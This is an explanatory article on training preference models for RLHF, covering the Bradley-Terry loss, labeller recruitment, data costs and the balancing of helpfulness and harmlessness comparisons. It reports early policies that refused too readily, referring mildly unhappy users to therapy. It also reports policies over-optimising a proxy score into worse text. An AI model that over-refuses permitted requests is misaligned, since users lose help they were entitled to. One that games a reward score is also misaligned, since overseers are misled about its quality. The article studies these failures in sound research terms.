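# Training preference models to predict human judgements: mixing data, choosing scale and testing on held-out comparisons

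## What a preference model predicts and how it learns

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two AI responses a person would choose. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better response. Once trained, the network takes a prompt and a single response and outputs a numerical score. If the training has worked, the response that people would prefer gets the higher score. Much of the literature calls this network a "reward model" because its score usually serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error that helps turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. The policy is the language model that produces the responses and may learn from the scores.

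### Why people need a stand-in

Reinforcement learning needs a judgement of every attempt the policy makes, and there are often hundreds of thousands of attempts or more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with Atari games and simulated robots, where an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. Having people judge all of it would have been too expensive, so they had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and trained a network on those judgements to predict the rest. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

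Text has the same imbalance. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid labelling. They then trained their policy for a million episodes, each of which produced a new summary that needed a score.

Preference models are trained on comparisons partly because judging responses is easier than writing them. Comparisons also have an advantage over marks out of ten: Christiano's group found that people gave consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent absolute scores. Both kinds of label record an annotator's judgement, and a preference model learns to predict the annotator's choice whatever the reason for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common ways a label can mislead: two reasonable annotators disagree, a longer answer looks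 more helpful, or an annotator prefers an answer that sounds confident but is wrong.

### One comparison from start to finish

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says the colour comes from the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A, and the label records only that choice.

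Suppose that a half-trained preference model gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.4. Turning two scores into a prediction takes a statistical model of choice, and the usual one is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every item in it has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A neural network's raw output can be negative, so builders write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) leaves:

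P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The gap in the example is 1, and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%.

Training then needs a measure of how bad the prediction was, the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the choice the person actually made. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, write it in terms of the two scores:

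loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Here r_good is the score of the response the person preferred. In the sky example the loss is 0.31, and it would have been 1.31 if the annotator had picked B. The training program averages the loss over a batch of comparisons and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average, which in this example widens A's lead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

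| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that A wins | Gap in Elo points | Loss if the person chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −347 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | −174 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 | 0.05 |

Each comparison adjusts the scores in proportion to how wrong the prediction was, measured as one minus the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This value is 0.27 in the example, 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and close to 1 when the model confidently predicted the other response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the adjustment as largest when the two scores are similar, but that holds only among pairs the model already orders correctly. This matters for data with labelling errors. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, that label adjusts the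 scores more than any close call does.

The formula also makes a fairly strong assumption about people. Score gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. This rules out circular preferences, which real people can have. Lambert adds, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, that preferences drift over time and shift with the framing of the question. The formula also predicts near-certainty when the gap is large, but people sometimes slip however obvious the answer. Christiano and his co-authors allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which caps any prediction at 95%. The standard loss above makes no such allowance.

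Another doubt is whether Bradley-Terry suits preference data. It suits tournaments, where each player meets many opponents, but a response in preference data may be compared with only one other. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) addresses this doubt and proves a convergence rate for neural-network versions of the model, which gives the practice some theoretical support. The practice works because the network computes a score from the text, so a comparison between two explanations of the sky can also change the scores of explanations the network has never seen.

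### Reading a score

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. The shift can also vary by prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A model could add 5 to the scores of all answers about cooking and subtract 5 from the scores of all answers about law without changing its loss. A single score, such as 2.3, therefore has no meaning on its own.

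Practitioners set the zero point of the scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their preference models for gender bias by comparing scores for sentences that differed only in a gendered word, since a single score could not show bias.

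Doubling every score widens the gaps between scores, so a predicted 73% chance that people will prefer one response to another becomes 88%. Researchers check such predictions against held-out comparisons, which are human choices kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the preferred response got the higher score. Calibration is how closely the predicted chances match how often people chose that way. Doubling the scores doesn't change accuracy but can ruin calibration, so neither measure can replace the other.

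Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same model with different units. A player who leads by a given number of points has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)). Comparing this with the Bradley-Terry formula shows that one unit of score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to a 64% win rate and a score gap of about 0.58. This conversion lets researchers compare predictions and real choices on one scale. Bai and colleagues used Elo only for crowdworkers' choices and scores only for the preference model's predictions. If a policy's average score rises by 1 but its Elo rating from crowdworkers rises by only 80, the preference model has overestimated the improvement.

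### The network

A preference model is usually a converted language model. A language model's last layer gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The builder replaces that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

Developers take a preference model's score from the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only its output there can reflect the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard method, with the outputs at all earlier tokens discarded. Askell's team found that adding a special marker at the end of the response sometimes improved results.

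The network scores each response separately, so ranking 16 responses to a prompt takes 16 runs, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

Training is short. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a preference model built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and trained on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. One pass through the data gave the best results. Stiennon's group also stopped after one pass. Their results varied enough with the order of the data and the random starting weights of the new layer that they trained three to ten copies and kept the best.

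A generative preference model instead keeps the language model's ordinary text output and gives its judgement in words, often after some written reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the generative and scalar approaches.

### Two uses: best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of a preference model is best-of-N. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Bai's team, who call this rejection sampling, mostly used N = 16 when they collected data this way. A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives one for every prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall gives two for one prompt and none for another.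 Lambert warns that the second method can favour easy prompts. It also compares scores across prompts, which can cause problems because training gives those scores no common zero point.

In reinforcement learning the policy does change. It writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimisation, in the early work) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process tends to wander into text unlike anything in the training comparisons, where the scores are least reliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, take responses that the trained policy writes, work out for each one how many times more probable it has become than it was under the original policy, take the logarithm, and average. Two identical policies have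 a divergence of zero. The reward for a single response is then:

reward = score − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

The constant β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon's group used 0.05, so a response that has become 20 times more probable loses 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 of a score unit. They included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the preference model was trained on. Bai's team suspected that they could have done without the penalty. They set β at 0.001, and since their divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty rarely reached 0.1.

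They also said that using the raw score as the reward is mostly a habit carried over from earlier work, and thought that punishing bad responses more heavily might be better. Whatever the formula, the score is still what OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* calls "only a proxy" for human preferences, and a policy optimized far enough to raise it ends up producing worse text.

### Where the method came from

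The statistics date from 1952, but the current line of work starts with Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Their annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, gathered in under an hour. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to large language models that summarized Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic studied how preference models improve with size, up to 52 billion parameters. They also introduced preference pre-training, an earlier training stage on cheap public data such as Stack Exchange votes. In 2022, Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic,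 applied these methods to open-ended conversation. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and, in the last phase, trained new models roughly every week. The core method has changed little since then, and the 2025 Nemotron model uses the same loss.

### The choices a builder faces

Most of the difficulty lies outside the formula. A builder has to decide, in roughly this order:

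1. whom to ask for comparisons, with what instructions, and which responses to show them;
2. how to mix comparisons about qualities that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness;
3. whether to add cheaper data, such as forum votes or labels from another AI, and what to filter out;
4. which loss to use, and whether the model should output a score or a written verdict;
5. how large a network to train, and how many comparisons to pay for;
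6. which held-out comparisons to test on, and what accuracy to expect when people disagree with one another;
7. how to find out whether the scores reflect length, style or flattery more than substance;
8. how much weight to give public benchmarks;
9. how far to train a policy against the finished model before going back to people for new comparisons.

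## Collecting the human comparisons

A preference model can only learn from the choices its labellers made, so developers have to decide early who will do the labelling, what to ask them and which responses to show them. Few developers publish how they made these decisions. Bai and colleagues described theirs in unusual detail in 2022, and other researchers still train on their comparisons, known as HH-RLHF.

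The labellers compared responses during live conversations. A labeller asked for help with any text-based task, read two responses, nearly always from language models with 52 billion parameters, and picked one. The conversation continued from that response, and the labeller's next message produced a new pair. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons.

In this arrangement, the person who asks the question also judges the answer. They know best what they wanted, but they may also reward a response for agreeing with them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether someone else should do the labelling. Using a second person is hardly practical in a live conversation, because the chat would have to wait for them at every turn.

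### Who labels

Bai's team began with US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data, and the team vetted only those 20. It assessed how sophisticated and varied their conversations were and ignored whether their labels matched anyone else's. The team conjectured that people who write well and draw a model into interesting discussions also judge its responses well. Workers who passed joined a "select" list, which later grew to about 30 people, half of them hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly by the hour. The MTurk workers, who were paid per task and so had a reason to hurry, still supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

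Researchers usually check quality by labelling a small "golden" set themselves, slipping it into everyone's work, and scoring each labeller against it and against the other labellers. Bai's team found this hard to apply to open-ended conversation. They had workers review one another's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult topics produced comparisons that were harder to decide, so their agreement scores were lower. A builder who dismisses labellers for low agreement may therefore lose the people who supply the hardest comparisons.

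The team's researchers measured agreement afterwards by labelling about 320 held-out comparisons. They agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of them, where chance would give 50%. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76% for an earlier summarization project and 73% for one on general instructions. Bai's team suspected an unlucky sample, since its preference model also scored several points lower on these 320 comparisons than on the full test set. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because training on thousands of noisy labels averages out some of the noise. Disagreement on this scale still limits any preference model's measured accuracy.

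Newer projects buy several labels for each pair and screen annotators more strictly. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, managed by two outside vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, coding questions went to people who had worked as software engineers, and three to five people labelled each pair. NVIDIA then kept the three labels that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure was calculated after outliers were removed, so it can't be compared directly with the 63%, which describes raw labels.

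*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese preference models, goes further by having two of its 29 professional annotators label each prompt independently and requiring them to reach 90% agreement. They discuss disagreements using written guidelines "rather than personal judgment", and serious disputes can go to the algorithm developers. This produces consistent labels, but the labels reflect how the annotators interpreted the guidelines, so they may differ from what an ordinary user would have picked.

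The choice of labellers also determines whose taste the model will predict. Of the 28 select workers who answered Bai's demographic survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Companies with a popular chatbot can also collect comparisons from their own users by showing them two responses and recording which one they click. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to build quality control into that process, which matters because nobody has vetted the users.

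### What the labellers are told

Bai's team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. The team told them to choose the more helpful and honest response and gave them worked examples. In one, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The model had no access to live prices, so the team called a confident "$317" a terrible answer. The best answer admitted the limitation and then offered a rough guess of a few hundred dollars.

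Such instructions have limited effect. The team told workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to fact-check specific claims, yet workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many projects leave the criteria vague on purpose, especially with experts, and expect the preference model to learn them from the labels. But experts too can be lazy about checking whether a citation supports a claim, and the model then learns from their lazy judgements. The paper suggests clear rubrics, or tools that show the cited passage.

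Wang's team at NVIDIA gave annotators tighter instructions. Those reviewing code had to check that it had enough comments and followed established style, and those working in languages other than English had to mark down responses written in the wrong language. All annotators wrote a sentence or two justifying their judgements. They could search the web but could not use a language model, presumably because the project was paying for human judgements.

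The time annotators spend on each comparison is easy to check. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) suggest 10 to 15 minutes for comparing two long research reports, and the team required a redo of any pair finished in under 3 minutes. The team named four qualities for annotators to consider but set no weights, because it wanted to learn how people trade them off.

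### Why asking for the more harmful response caused trouble

For harmlessness, Bai's team used the same interface but gave workers a different task. Workers acted as red-teamers, trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picking the *more* harmful response at each turn. The team wanted to see how far people could push the models.

Within a single pair, it hardly matters whether workers are asked to pick the better or the worse response, because the builder can count the other one as preferred. The problem is that the conversation continues from the response the worker picks. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery. In one response the model offers a tip, and in the other it explains why it won't help and tries to talk the worker out of it. The worker picks the tip, so the conversation in which the model argued back ends after one turn, and nobody ever compares two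 good ways of continuing it. The models learned from this data what to avoid, but the team concluded that beyond the first turn they never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like.

Flat refusal was the easiest way to a high harmlessness score, because "I can't answer that" takes little skill to learn and is hard to beat if the only aim is to do no harm. Early in the project, many of the trained policies responded to any displeasure from users by telling them to seek therapy or professional help. The team had wanted a model that could behave like a "hostage negotiator", explaining the problem with a harmful request and persuading the person to drop it.

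They advised others to have workers choose the response that moves the conversation in the better direction. But in early versions of the experiment, workers sometimes got confused by having to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at once, and mislabelled pairs. The instructions have to explain that the worker plays one role when writing and another when choosing.

### Ties and strength of preference

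Bai's workers answered on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The scale had no midpoint for recording a tie, but the instructions told workers to click near the middle when two responses seemed equally good or bad. The team then dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and treated the rest as equally weighted choices between two responses. The held-out comparisons went through the same filter, so accuracy measured on them excludes the pairs that workers rated closest. A project that keeps its near-ties can expect lower accuracy from an equally good model.

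Ties are common when people can declare them. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers label every pair and say how strong their preference is. About 26% of the individual labels were ties, which the *ResponseRank* experiments excluded from training and testing. NVIDIA's annotators had six levels of preference and a button for "neither response is valid", and NVIDIA removed a pair if even one annotator clicked that button. The annotators had no button for a tie, but their scores for a pair could still average to zero. NVIDIA published those pairs but left them out of training.

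Recording strength takes little extra work, and a builder may later want to train on it. The labels need careful interpretation, though, because vendors seem to use the scale differently. Scale AI's scores for NVIDIA's general, science and coding questions clustered around "better", while Translated's scores for the multilingual questions clustered near zero. Wang's team suggests that one vendor may train its annotators to give stronger verdicts, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the models' responses differed less.

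The format also determines how many comparisons each prompt yields. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets with different formats. In PRISM, users rate each response from 1 to 100, so four responses with different ratings give six ordered pairs, each with a margin. In Community Alignment, users pick the best of four responses, which gives three pairs and no order among the other three responses.

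### Which model writes the responses

Annotators can only express a preference between the responses they are shown. Zhang and Milli give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, collecting more labels won't reveal this difference.

To test how often this happens, their team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and collected responses from 21 language models to the same everyday prompts. People varied widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and in whether they put security or self-expression first. In English, the models' answers were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, the set included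 a traditional answer about 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" at once raised that to 60%. Policies trained on comparisons from one model prompted this way learned people's differing values better than policies trained on ordinary samples from all 21.

HH-RLHF also lacks variety, since both responses usually came from the same family of models. Shen and colleagues found far more pairs of near-duplicate responses in it than in UltraFeedback, where AI models wrote and labelled the responses. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped a preference model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. How much the responses differ overall may therefore matter less than how much they differ in the quality the builder wants to learn about. NVIDIA got variety by sampling from 17 models and always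 pairing responses from two different models.

Variety can conflict with the aim of collecting on-policy data, which are comparisons of responses like those the policy will write. A policy in training drifts towards text that the preference model scores less reliably, so Bai's team kept replacing the models that the workers talked to.

### Three tranches and a test of fresh data

The first set of comparisons, called base, used responses from a 52-billion-parameter model that the team had trained to behave as if a prompt of exemplary conversations always came before the chat. For the second, workers saw best-of-N responses, usually best of 16, picked by an early preference model. The third used responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the team updated these policies roughly every week for about five weeks.

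| Tranche | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly refreshed policies | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The accuracy column comes from a single preference model trained on all three tranches and tested on held-out comparisons from each. Accuracy falls because the responses improved, and two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, since their scores are closer and their differences subtler. The model had also seen fewer examples of very good responses. A builder who refreshes the data every week should therefore expect accuracy on the newest comparisons to fall even if the preference model is getting better, and should compare successive versions on the same test set.

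Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the refreshed data to earlier ones, but the comparison was unfair because the newer policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. In a controlled test, the team trained one preference model on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on an equal-sized mix with about 15,000 from each tranche. It then trained a policy against each preference model, with identical settings and for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mix.

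This is good evidence that the kind of comparisons matters as well as the number, though it comes from only one pair of runs. The mix contained both best-of-16 and weekly data, so we can't separate the benefit of refreshing the policy from the benefit of showing workers better responses. The prompts used in reinforcement learning also differed, because each run took them from its own comparisons. Bai's team also thought its workers had probably improved over the project, which would mean the later comparisons had better labels as well as better responses.

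Refreshing also has a drawback, because reinforcement learning narrows the range of things a policy writes and therefore the range of comparisons people can make. To limit this, the team showed workers several versions of the policy at once.

Later experiments complicate the case for on-policy data, but most of them concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. *AIR* (2025) got its best results by pairing one response from the model in training with responses from outside models. This mix scored 1.38 points higher than outside responses alone and 2.56 points higher than the model's own responses alone. According to *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base model learned more from a much stronger model's responses than from its own, while instruction-tuned models did worse when trained on outside responses. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found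 that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference in open-ended writing.

These results don't carry over directly to preference models. In DPO the policy learns from the pairs themselves, so strong responses from elsewhere can serve as examples to copy. A preference model has to score new responses from the policy, so there is a stronger reason to collect comparisons of responses like the policy's own. Lambert treats the need for such comparisons as a working assumption in the field and concedes that it is "not well documented".

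### Cost and openness in 2026

Estimates of the price of one comparison differ by a factor of hundreds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 for its own. It used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for labour alone, based on what Anthropic paid crowdworkers for a red-teaming project in 2022. An AI-labelled pair costs one or two cents. Experts cost far more. Recruiters now offer attorneys up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a 10-to-15-minute comparison would cost $67 to $100.

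Most large buyers go through vendors. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the early batches to calibrate the instructions and throws away more of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A team whose training pipeline isn't ready by then has to keep paying for comparisons between responses from a model it has little confidence in. It can't easily postpone, since vendors book their annotators weeks ahead. ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that high-quality human data for this stage of training costs more than the computing.

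AI companies now also pay people to write criteria for good answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site about people who train AI to replace them, follows a writer recruited by the data company Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people invented user requests, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. The article reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for such criteria because training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable.

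Companies publish very little of the comparison data they buy. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release it, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have published all its human preference data along with the collection methods. The largest open collections, Community Alignment (233,319 comparisons) and HelpSteer3-Preference (40,476), were not part of any such release.

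Public collections also differ a good deal in quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models on several of them and had an AI judge rate the results. Training on HelpSteer3 gave better results than training on HH-RLHF, even though the test prompts came from HH-RLHF. Better labelling may explain part of the gap, but the researchers also trained the models to imitate the preferred responses, and those in HelpSteer3 came from newer and stronger models.

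Even HelpSteer3 is becoming out of date. Its responses come from models that were popular in August 2024, so a preference model trained on it today has to score responses from policies more than two years newer than those its labellers judged. *RightDiff* (November 2026), which presents a generative preference model, still relies on HelpSteer3 for human-annotated preferences.

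## Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data

A developer who has collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately usually wants one preference model that can score a response to any prompt. But the two sets often reward opposite behaviour. People prefer instructions to a refusal when someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, and the refusal when someone asks how to rob a bank. The wording of the refusal may be identical in both cases, so a model can only score it correctly by taking the prompt into account. Bai and colleagues suggest that their preference models may in effect classify the prompt first and then apply the matching standard.

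### Training on one kind and testing on the other

Bai's team trained preference models on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, to see how strongly the two standards conflict. Every mixture held 42,000 comparisons. The team repeated the series at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other kind.

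A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance, because it shows that the model has learned something highly relevant to the test but applies it backwards. If a model scores 12%, reversing the sign of its scores would make it right 88% of the time. A model at 50% has learned nothing relevant to the test, so more data of the missing kind would simply fill the gap. Helpfulness data teaches a model to reward compliance, but the compliant response loses in the harmlessness comparisons. Adding harmlessness data therefore has to reverse the model's preference for compliance, and only for some prompts.

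Bai's team published these results as curves. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) give exact figures for smaller models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 preference models on HH-RLHF, starting from six base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They used only the helpfulness comparisons for some models, only the harmlessness comparisons for others, and both for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark for preference models, where guessing would give 50%.

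| Test pairs | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |
| Other prompts that deserve a refusal | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Safe prompts that sound dangerous, answer is better | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Ordinary instructions, strong model against weak one | 87% | 18% | 88% |

The last row compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The models trained only on harmlessness preferred Alpaca's response in 82% of the pairs, although none of these prompts called for caution. The models trained on both kinds did well on ordinary instructions, but they still did worse than chance on dangerous requests.

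### Larger models are less sensitive to the ratio

That failure on dangerous requests depends heavily on model size. In Bai's experiment, the small models did best in a fairly narrow range of mixtures near the middle, and their average accuracy fell on both sides of it. The large models did about equally well over a wide range of mixtures, and their accuracy dropped steeply only near the two ends. A developer with a large model can get the ratio somewhat wrong without losing much accuracy, as long as the data includes reasonable amounts of both kinds.

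Because the total was fixed, every harmlessness comparison added to a mixture replaced a helpfulness comparison. That makes for a clean experiment, but few developers would throw away comparisons they have paid for in order to reach a neater ratio. The alternative is to keep everything and give one kind more influence on training:

L = L_helpful + w × L_harmless

Here L_helpful and L_harmless are the losses on the two kinds of comparison, and w is the weight on harmlessness. Bai's team had more helpfulness data than harmlessness data and tried weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Average accuracy over the two kinds was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with a weight of 1. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 points for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter model.

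The best weights gave the two kinds of data roughly equal influence in training. The team's first two tranches held about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If each comparison enters the sum once, harmlessness carries 31% of the total weight at w = 1, 48% at w = 2, 58% at w = 3 and 82% at w = 10. The team's reported average also counts the two kinds equally, so this result is not surprising. The best weight would probably be different for a developer who cares more about one kind of mistake.

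Tanwar and Atanasova's figures show the same effect of size, although they stress the harm that mixing does. For each of the three SmolLM2 base models they used, the table below compares the average accuracy of the two single-purpose models, each tested on its own kind of HH-RLHF comparison, with the mixed model's accuracy on both kinds together.

| Parameters | Single-purpose models | Mixed model | Cost of mixing | Mixed model on dangerous requests |
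|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 points | 15% |
| 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 points | 36% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 point | 69% |

The older GPT-2 models show no such trend. Mixing lowered their scores by 3.5 to 5.9 points, with the largest drop in the largest model, though that model's results also varied considerably between training runs. Still, the SmolLM2 figures agree with Bai's in showing that mixing these two datasets mainly hurts small models, so a pilot on a small model will tend to exaggerate the penalty.

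### Where the conflict comes from

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, write out how one kind of data can undo the effect of another. Let g_help and g_harm be the gradients of the two losses, meaning the directions in which a small change to the network's weights raises each loss fastest. After one training step of size η on a mixture with weights w_help and w_harm, the helpfulness loss changes by approximately:

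−η × (w_help × |g_help|² + w_harm × g_help · g_harm)

The squared term is the model's progress from helpfulness data, and the other term is the side effect of the harmlessness data. If both kinds of data change the model's parameters in similar ways, the dot product g_help · g_harm is positive and the harmlessness data helps the model judge helpfulness. If the changes oppose each other, the dot product is negative, and a large enough negative value makes the model worse at judging helpfulness. When the dot product is close to zero, the weight given to harmlessness data barely affects helpfulness, which would explain the flat curves of Bai's larger models.

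Tanwar and Atanasova looked inside their networks for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. For each single-purpose model, they selected the 10% of neurons that were most active on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one kind of data never lowered it by much more than a point.

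They then copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed models, once from the helpfulness model and once from the harmlessness model. On harmlessness tests, the two transplants tended to move accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests, they showed almost no pattern, so the evidence that the two standards compete for the same neurons applies only to judgements about harm.

Larger networks may suffer less because they separate the two kinds of prompt better. Bai's team tested this by measuring how unusual the model's internal activity was on a given prompt, compared with its activity on ordinary helpfulness prompts. Given one ordinary prompt and one red-team prompt, the best version of the method scored the red-team prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time, without having used any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the figure was 94% for the 52-billion-parameter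 model and 86% for the 13-million-parameter one. Since even the small model could mostly tell the prompts apart, recognising them is probably only part of its difficulty.

### A skill that mixed in at no cost

Different kinds of data don't always conflict. Bai's team also combined its helpfulness and harmlessness data with the summary comparisons that Stiennon's group had collected. The team rewrote each comparison as a chat in which a user asks for a summary of an article, to match the format of the other data. For both summaries and conversation, large preference models trained on the mixture did as well as models trained only on that kind of data.

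Helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to combine because doing what the user asked counts in a response's favour under one standard and against it under the other. The standards for a good summary and a good conversation also differ, but they rarely contradict each other. Requests to summarise an article are easy to recognise, so there are few borderline prompts where the model might apply the wrong standard.

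### How a bad balance shows in the policy

A preference model can be fairly accurate on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and still produce a policy that refuses too much, as happened with the early policies that referred mildly unhappy users to therapy. Bai's team found the cause by tracking the policy's scores during reinforcement learning, separately for helpfulness and red-team prompts, and comparing them with the scores of the responses in the original preference data.

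The policy's scores on red-team prompts had risen to the top end of the range found in the comparisons, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the ordinary range. The team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness, which a stock refusal can satisfy, and under-optimised for helpfulness.

The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. A developer thus has two ratios to set: the mix of comparisons that trains the preference model and the mix of prompts that trains the policy. Changing the prompt mix takes far fewer resources because the preference model stays the same, but a developer can overcorrect. In the team's final run, the policy did not improve at telling good responses from bad ones in the harmlessness comparisons, and the team suspected that it had used too many helpfulness prompts.

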